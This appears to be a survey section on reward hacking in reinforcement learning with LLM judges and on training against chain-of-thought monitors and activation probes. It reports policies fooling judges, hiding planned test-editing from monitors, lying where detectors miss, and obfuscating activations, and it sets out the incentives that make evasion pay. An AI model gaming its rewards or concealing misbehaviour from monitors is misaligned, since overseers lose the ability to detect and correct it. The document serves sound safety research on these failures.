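When a habit accompanies good answers, training reinforces both, so the policy soon produces the habit often enough for the bonus to reinforce it directly. Six runs is a small sample, though, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a habit is. Wang and colleagues think two of the runs showed no hacking because the habits were rare.

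Once hacking had begun, most habits spread quickly, but the fixed format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other habits. The format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

A developer usually can't see $B$, so the team also tested whether a language-model agent could tell when hacking began from the training logs alone. The best version compared early and late answers, guessed what the hack was, and counted how often it occurred. Its estimates were off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the sixth. Monitors that read the outputs step by step, without comparing stages of training, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

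### The judge's ability or the gap to the policy

Hacking might get worse as a policy becomes more capable than its judge, at a rate that depends on the gap between them. Alternatively, some judges might be easier to fool, whatever the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing different policies with different judges.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks were school-level word problems from GSM8K. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion weights and came from several model families. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was right. There were 12 pairs of policy and judge, most with two to four training runs.

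No pairing of policy and judge improved average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on 200 held-out problems, even at its best checkpoint. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% over 150 steps, while the judge's acceptance rate for the same answers rose from 57% to 91%. With the weakest OLMo judge, accuracy fell to 2%, and the judge accepted nearly every answer. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points on a larger test. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward, so its failure to improve with the judges is not evidence against them.

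Accuracy on the training answers was misleading here. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, by as much as 24 points, but in the cases Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples looked more like the answer that was already most likely, and the accuracy of that answer hardly changed.

To measure hacking, Wang took the judge's false positive rate on wrong answers and calculated how much of the remaining room had gone:

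$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-weight judge, the rate went from 26.5% to about 86%, so $h$ = 0.595/0.735, or 0.81.

The most informative comparison tests whether the gap or the judge itself determines how quickly $h$ rises. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUROC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The small policy with the 3-billion-weight judge has a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 in the judge's favour, while the larger policy with a 7-billion-weight judge has a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined the speed, $h$ should have risen no faster with the first pair. Instead, it reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the first pair and 90 with the second. It also levelled off at 0.82 with the first pair, compared with 0.41 with the second. A second planned comparison also suggested that the gap does not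 determine the speed.

Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher starting AUROC were fooled less deeply by the end (correlation −0.69). The data are not enough to separate the effect of the judge's ability on the speed of hacking from the effect of the gap. Starting AUROC also doesn't fully predict how deeply a judge will be fooled. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.89 with the smaller policy, but $h$ levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Even the best of these judges came to accept about half of all wrong answers. One such answer was correct at every step except the last addition, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

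These results are weak evidence about what happens when a small judge trains a much larger policy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, a judge with 0.6 billion weights graded the 1.5-billion-weight policy, but the judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policy hacked this judge no faster than it hacked a 1.5-billion-weight judge, although both judges were so easy to fool that the extent of the hacking could hardly have differed.

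### Predicting the first weakness

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer, but a policy can only learn the ones it sometimes writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. For each kind of bad answer, they estimate how often the policy writes it before training, $p$, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, FPR. With $N$ answers per training step, the *exposure* is

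$$N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers of that kind per step. Suppose that $N$ = 256. If the policy writes one kind 3% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 4.6. A kind that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The prediction is that the policy exploits the first kind sooner, although the second fools the judge more often.

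Lyu and colleagues tested this with a Qwen2.5 policy of 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges that could see the correct answer, and 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content. On its own, the policy produced such answers in only 19 of nearly 175,000 samples, and training runs that started from it showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added examples of each kind to an earlier round of fine-tuning, in amounts that didn't depend on how easily the judges accepted them.

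Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the first kind of exploit to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6 runs, and the kind that the policy wrote most often spread first in 2. Exploitation also began in roughly half as many steps when exposure was twice as high, which suggests that a policy needs a certain number of wrongly rewarded answers, between 234 and 804 in these runs, before it starts exploiting the judge.

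In six further runs, the researchers added only two kinds, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would lead to different predictions. They recorded their forecasts before training, and the forecasts based on exposure were right about the winner and the range of steps in all six runs. In four other runs, they used a rule to block one kind, as a developer might after finding a flaw. The policy exploited a different kind in all four, and the researchers had correctly predicted which one from exposure in three of them.

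A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, which another team had fine-tuned to check answers, was more accurate than the original model (97.9% compared with 93.3%). But it accepted two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

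Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this. An empty answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.58 if it is one of six accepted. A flawed judge is therefore most dangerous on prompts that the policy rarely solves, which are often the ones developers want to train on.

The method needs only samples from the starting policy and a set of test answers for the judge. But someone has to list the kinds of bad answer first, which is feasible for empty answers and much harder for a fluent solution with one wrong sum. Exposure also predicts only the first habit the policy develops. In several runs, another kind of bad answer that the judge accepted more readily later became dominant.

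### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy called *rubric dropout*, which gives their paper its name. At each training step, it removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Before rescaling, dropout multiplies the average advantage by a constant and adds noise that depends on how an answer's lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one through a single criterion worth 6 and the other through six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 6 or 0, so its standard deviation is 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A trick that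 satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gives a less reliable signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

For Qwen3-8B, 50% dropout raised Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the judge grades the full rubric anyway. At 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below the baseline, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

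The science result is fairly convincing, but the medical gains may be noise. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated only one dropout run, with a 4-billion-weight policy on medicine, and the two scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The baseline scored 23.2%, so one run showed a gain of 3 points and the other showed none.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On science, the score with 50% dropout still fell 16 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without it. The medical peaks were almost the same, 31.5% and 31.2%. A developer who can run a stronger judge every 20 steps could stop at the peak and do better than either run did later, so dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is.

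Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so dropping one criterion leaves the others in place. If three criteria repeat a requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* raises this chance to 50% by grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. However, the comparison with the largest gain used the weaker of the two repeated runs, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs.

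### Gradient regularisation

Another remedy leaves the judge alone and changes how the policy learns. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that hacked rewards are often sharp peaks. If an answer fools the judge only because of some odd formatting, a slight change to the policy loses the reward. A good answer should keep most of its reward when the wording changes a little. The method therefore penalises steepness:

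$$\text{maximise}\;\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, training computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction leads to steeper ground, and the update steers away from it.

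The experiments used GSM8K with a judge of 1.5 billion weights that could see the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy after training:

| Training method | 0.5-billion-weight policy | 1.5-billion-weight policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
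| Rule-based checker, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and tags, and the larger one lost nearly all its ability to answer correctly. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse and clearly outperformed the KL penalty. In a test with several judges, training with a weaker judge and gradient regularisation matched training with a stronger judge and no regularisation. This is useful to anyone who wants a cheap evaluator, although a reliable checker still gave better results for both policies.

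The penalty adds little computation. In a related mathematics experiment, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer. The developer also has to choose $\gamma$, and the best value is hard to identify without a trusted measure of quality.

The theory assumes continuous outputs, although text is discrete, and covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A judge that rewards self-praise in almost any wording has a broad, flat error. Gradient regularisation might not help with such errors and, according to the paper, could even steer the policy towards them. The gradient also grew as hacking began, which could serve as a warning with no extra work, but it might not grow during a broad failure because the error is flat.

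### Judges that reason and models that debate

A judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In Wang's GSM8K experiments, the judges had to answer yes or no immediately. A judge that first worked through the sum might have caught the error in 5 + 8 + 28. In the work by Ye and Benton described earlier, policies took longer to overoptimise against proxies that wrote an assessment before scoring. This gives some support for having judges reason first, though differences in the proxies' training data may also explain the result.

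Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o mini's prices as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At those prices, a verdict costs about 0.02 cents if the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes almost nothing. If the judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the verdict costs about 0.08 cents, which is nearly four times as much but still far cheaper than switching to Sonnet.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing verdicts before the judge. A debater could point out that the "causes" heading in answer B has nothing useful under it, and the judge would then only have to check that claim. The method relies on flaws being easier to point out than to hide. However, the debaters can also learn to exploit any bias the judge has.

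Debate would probably take more compute than the other remedies. Generating text already takes up most of a training step, and two debaters who each write as much as the policy would roughly triple the amount of text generated. None of the judge-hacking experiments in this section tested debate, so there is no measured benefit to weigh against the extra compute.

### Training on beneficial traits

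Rewards based on written criteria can also have good effects well beyond the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited but that they can't find. A good answer has to retract the claim clearly and avoid inventing another source.

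These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary data only. The researchers then tested both on 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness that weren't in the training data and varied in format and grading method. The first model did better on 44 of them (83%), with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

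Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose special data came only from health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In another control, they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. The reward criteria therefore mattered, not just exposure to the conversations.

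More frequent refusals explain part of the difference. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But on prompts that both models answered, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, less than half the overall gain.

Judge hacking is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because a policy that had only learned one judge's weaknesses probably wouldn't improve under so many different tests. However, the paper doesn't specify what applied the criteria during training. It may have been a language model with a rubric, but its size and quality are unknown, so the result can't show that a small or cheap judge would be enough. The special data was also only 5% of the total, so training probably put much less pressure on the evaluator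 than it did in the runs where judges failed. Nobody has reported what happens when such training continues for longer or uses a larger share of this data.

The improved behaviour was also harder to undo. Under a prompt to give bad medical advice, the trained model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.12, while the comparison model's fell by 0.25. After fine-tuning on harmful medical answers, the trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This second comparison is weaker evidence that the traits themselves made the difference, because any long round of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

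## Rewards from monitors of reasoning and internal activations

Training a model on a monitor's verdicts risks making the monitor stop tracking misbehaviour. The developer would then end up with a worse model, as when a judge's grades stop tracking quality, but would also lose a way of finding out that the model is worse.

Developers have the most to lose when they train against a monitor of the chain of thought, because the chain of thought is so informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning normally doesn't grade the reasoning, so the model can write down any thought without losing reward. Training also favours reasoning that helps to earn reward, so a plan to cheat tends to appear there if cheating earns reward. Penalising the reasoning gives the model an incentive to leave the plan out.

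In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. GPT-4o monitored one of OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, a much better programmer than GPT-4o, while that model trained on coding tasks. The reasoning model found two ways to pass the tests without doing the requested work, and a simple text search could identify these cases afterwards. GPT-4o flagged 95% of them when it read the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. In both setups, about four in five flags were for these two cheats, and some of the others were for different kinds of cheating. A weaker model can therefore monitor a stronger one, at least while the stronger one states its plans in its reasoning.

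### Penalising a stated intention to cheat

Baker and colleagues then tested adding the monitor's verdict to the reward. They trained a less capable reasoning model on coding tasks and told it not to edit the tests, though it could. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the edited tests but failed once the researchers undid the edits. Without a monitor in the reward, the model cheated increasingly often. Halfway through training, GPT-4o detected almost every case by reading only the model's reasoning.

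A second policy was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag the solution. This policy wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less often. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's true positive rate fell to near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 solutions cheat and the monitor flags 57. The developer knows that something is wrong and can repair the tests. If 30 cheat and the monitor flags none, the policy has improved, but the developer has no reason to look for the flaw in the tests.

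The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, not the actions. Baker and colleagues say that cheating this simple could escape it only for that reason, so the result doesn't show that a monitor with the whole transcript would fail. More complicated cheating may also be hard to carry out without written reasoning. They expect this protection to weaken in larger models, which can do more work without writing it down.

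The same monitor can also filter solutions after training, rejecting flagged ones until one passes. Baker and colleagues compared the two uses with a limit of 32 attempts. Early in training, the policy with the monitor in its reward produced more genuine solutions than the policy trained without it, without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly for the policy trained with the monitor, but stayed low for the other. By the middle of training, however, the policy trained without the monitor cheated so openly that the filter often rejected all 32 attempts.

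Few real tasks offer a direct measure of cheating that would show when to stop training, so Baker and colleagues suggest not rewarding or penalizing the reasoning at all and accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model. They call this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". Even then, if developers fix only the flaws that the monitor reveals, the cheating it misses continues to earn reward.

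### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the task

Some rewards on reasoning give a model nothing to hide. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a Google DeepMind paper that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists as related work, names three cases in its title. They are easiest to see by splitting the reward into a part for the outcome and a part for the reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

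The outcome reward and the monitor's penalty conflict when the behaviour with the highest outcome reward involves reasoning that the monitor penalises. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and the monitor cancels the reward for openly planned cheating. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 on average, open cheating earns 0, and concealed cheating earns 1. Under this penalty, the policy with the highest average reward is to cheat and conceal it.

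If the developer repairs the tests so that cheating always fails them, concealed cheating earns 0 too. The same penalty on reasoning then gives the model no reason to conceal anything. Whether the parts conflict therefore depends on both the environment and the monitor. A developer who doesn't know about a flaw in the tests may misclassify the case.

An orthogonal reward targets something that doesn't affect the outcome, such as whether the reasoning uses British or American spelling. An aligned reward favours reasoning that also leads to better outcomes, such as checking a calculation before giving the answer. The boundaries can be hard to draw in practice. Baker and colleagues warn that even a seemingly harmless penalty on length could make a model do more of its reasoning in its activations, where a text monitor can't detect it.

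Setting $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ to zero doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with a monitor that sees only the outputs can still make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

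### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had read the chains of thought of models it later released. It found the problem by building an automatic check for such errors and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

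For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the full records of the model's attempts). OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and a benchmark score for how well a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

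Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have raised. The evidence rules out a large effect but not a rare one. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The lower reward would then apply to 0.015 × 0.001 of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the benchmark score stayed the same.

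Even so few cases could matter because frontier training runs are so large. In the review's example, the run involved ten trillion tokens and access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grades, a rate that OpenAI's comparison couldn't exclude. The changed grades would then cover 10 trillion × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of them involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties that OpenAI tested didn't change much. Redwood found this persuasive for those properties, but mentions of misaligned goals might respond at a different rate.

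Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such mentions. If they did, a monitor would probably still detect plans for harmful actions, and the main loss would be evidence about the models' goals. Redwood also notes that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic has made similar errors. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought. Redwood suspects that other influences on reasoning, including fine-tuning on text from earlier models and the spillover that Drori and colleagues describe, may matter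 more than these small exposures.

### Lie detectors that help to label the data

A probe can read a model's activations without relying on what the model writes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a probe could help train an honest model. They imagined cheap labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth unless they notice it, and expensive labellers, who always recognise a lie. Responses that the probe flags go to an expensive labeller.

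Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful response and a lie. They counted a response as a lie only if the preceding context directly contradicted it. They trained a simple classifier on 5% of the examples to detect lies from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then used it to help label the rest. Instead of using real labellers, they simulated labellers' preferences with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The simulated labellers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The paper reports that they preferred a detected lie to the truth 5% of the time, but its formula gives 12%.

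These scores show what evasion is worth. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a policy that always lies, and whose lies are no harder to catch than average, earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

This is more than the reward of 1 for honesty only if $t$ is below one third. At $t = 0.7$, such a policy receives −0.1. A policy that gets more reward from lying than from honesty against that detector must have learned which lies the detector misses.

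Reinforcement learning with GRPO often produced such policies. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the final policy's responses were lies. Results for three individual policies show how much the detector and the training method matter:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Final responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
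| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO policies kept their rate of lying below 25% across the realistic range of detectors. Because DPO trains on fixed pairs, the policy gets no feedback on which of its own lies succeed. The rate rose gradually as the labels favoured lies more often. However, methods that let the policy explore usually give better results on ordinary tasks.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a penalty weight below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as the weight rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, the weight made much less difference. A strong penalty can protect honesty only if the starting model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong penalty is practical for frontier reasoning models, given the trend towards weaker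 penalties.

Making the detector sensitive enough to catch 91% of lies instead of 68% also raised false alarms from about 1 in 1,000 honest responses to 1 in 100, and each alarm requires an expensive label. With the same detector, GRPO generally led to more lying when the reward model predicted more accurately which lies would go undetected.

The deceptive policies mostly evaded the detector without fully degrading it. For the one that lied in 93% of its responses, almost all scores were below the alarm threshold used in labelling, but many were still well above the scores of truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but caused more false alarms. All experiments used a single dataset and models with at most 8 billion weights. The models had already learned to be honest before the experiment, so results for a less honest starting model could be worse.

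### Honest and obfuscated results in a coding task

In the *Obfuscation Atlas*, the source of the argument about direct and indirect pressure, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a setting in which cheating comes more naturally. Their policy must write a short Python function and can see the test case that will score it. It can solve the task or write code that only returns the expected answer for that case. Because of a penalty on length, the second option earns the highest reward, but a probe for deception lowers that reward when it detects the cheat.

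They distinguish three results, which a developer can tell apart by running the probe on the same text twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's:

| Result | Behaviour | Probe score, original model | Probe score, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solves the task | Low | Low |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats | Low | Low |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats | High | Low |

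An obfuscated policy has changed what it writes, so its text would have passed the probe from the beginning. With obfuscated activations, the trained model represents the same text differently. The probe can't distinguish the first two results, so the researchers also needed to know whether the code solved the task.

Larger penalties for triggering the probe and for KL divergence both made honest policies more likely. The probe penalty reduces the reward for detected cheating. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to an honest starting model, which rarely writes either the cheat or the unusual text that accompanies it. When both penalties were high enough, the policies were honest and solved as many of this environment's tasks as policies that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues tested.

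They also found that activations change even when the reward includes no probe. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the task, the AUROC of general deception probes for detecting the cheating fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, a probe usually rates the cheating as more honest than the honest code. Over the same training, the share of responses in which the models endorsed this kind of cheating rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models may have come to treat it as legitimate, which would leave little deception for a probe to detect.

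Adding a probe penalty didn't increase this *representation drift*. But the drift also occurs without the penalty, so a probe can stop working during training even if the developer never trains on it. New probes trained on examples of this particular cheat detected it perfectly (AUROC 1.00), so the activations still contained the information, but in a form the general probes no longer detected.

### Probes on a frozen copy

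A developer can prevent drift in the policy's activations from affecting the reward by running the probe on a copy of the model from before training. The copy processes the policy's text and the probe scores the copy's activations, so the score can change only if the text changes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma 3 12B.

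Two probes find factual claims in a long answer and estimate which are false. The policy then maintains, retracts or corrects each suspect claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores become the reward. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, which checked the claims with web search. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by the copy's ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic, so nonsensical text that scored well on the probe would still get little reward.

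The final system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained policy writing fewer false claims, and 13 came directly from corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting those corrections and retractions while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58% figure also depends on sampling 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose among them. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction similar to the 31% that the trained policy achieved without inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes during writing rather than from training on them.

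Even so, the probes were useful as evaluators. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of rewards cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search. The probes also ranked responses better than Gemma, the model whose activations they read. When the researchers used Gemma's written grades of its own corrections to select the best of 256, the success rate was nearly 15 points lower than when they used the probes. A model's activations can apparently contain information about the quality of a response that its written grades don't reflect.

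The researchers found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the reward probes. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. They think the intended behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probe, but caution that longer training could change this. The task probably helped, because the model can always honestly admit uncertainty, whereas it may be unable to solve a coding task honestly. Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and measured the final result, which weakens the evidence, although the team also checked samples by hand.

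### Probes on the model being trained

A frozen copy requires extra computation because a second model has to process every response. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) instead ran their probes on the policy's current activations, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. They compared the probes with a language-model judge with 235 billion weights. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which answered without a chain of thought. They trained it ten times in each setting, each time with the data in a different order.

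Most of the experiments used programming problems that the model initially solved about 20% of the time. A flaw let the model pass by replacing the tests. When training simply subtracted a penalty for each alarm, most runs still ended in cheating, whether the monitor read the model's reasoning or its internal activations. Artificial monitors that gave correct verdicts except for random errors did as well as the real ones or better, even at 90% or 70% accuracy, because the model can't learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern.

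The rewards explain why 90% accuracy can be enough. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and an alarm subtracts 3. When cheating began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so the average rewards were

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honesty gets more reward than cheating as long as the monitor stays 90% accurate. A real monitor that starts at 90% may not stay there, because its accuracy on the policy's cheating can fall during training. With 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives an expected reward of 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, so a weak monitor is unsafe even if its errors are random.

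In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to write text that the probe missed. Its activations changed only after cheating had become common, so that the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The difference averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to cause this change, contrary to the finding of Taufeeque and colleagues.

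Two further results support them. The drift was larger when the monitor accounted for more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (0.24). It also disappeared when the team discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them, even though some of those runs still ended in cheating, so cheating alone can't explain the drift. The two studies' results may differ because honest solutions were harder to find in the newer one. Gupta and Jenner had earlier seen activations change in an extreme case, where a model was rewarded for harmful text that a probe missed and so had no honest way to score well.

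Discarding flagged responses thus protected the probe better than penalties did, which fits the earlier estimate that discarding roughly halves the incentive to evade, but it made no difference with the language-model judge. Penalty strength involved a similar trade-off. When penalties were weak or rare, the policy kept cheating and didn't need to evade the monitor. The strongest penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer. Under it, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that merely kept the probe's score low.

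Easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor. They give the policy more honest successes to learn from. On problems that the untrained model solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the harder set. When cheating appeared, it began about 70 steps later on average.

The team then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the policy could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it could gain by inventing details in a biography. For the new designs, the team lowered the alarm threshold and used easier prompts. They also discarded responses that a probe flagged, or replaced the judge with a stronger one.

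| Task | Monitor | Effect of a simple penalty | Change in reward hacking with the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

The probe for biographies detected 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy learned to write, so using its outputs better could achieve little. No design in the study eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance. The policy was also small, and the researchers knew which flaw it would exploit in each case. This knowledge helped them choose the monitors and measure the result.

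### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers reject this kind of training altogether. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current approaches to AI safety: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He reasons that because every detector misses some bad thoughts, penalising the ones it finds favours partly good thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect.

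In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the techniques they use to analyse that process. He reasons that developers rely on those techniques to learn that a model is misbehaving, and that training on them makes them less reliable where they matter most. The argument is weaker if a developer has several techniques that fail independently, because training on one would then leave the others usable.

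Neel Nanda, who co-authored the study with Wong, defends research on using internals in training. He argues that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow pressure on behaviour but forbid it on internals. He adds that some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He therefore considers it an empirical question which signals remain reliable after training. The researcher John Wentworth accepts the comparison with outputs but concludes that developers shouldn't train against detectors of bad outputs either.

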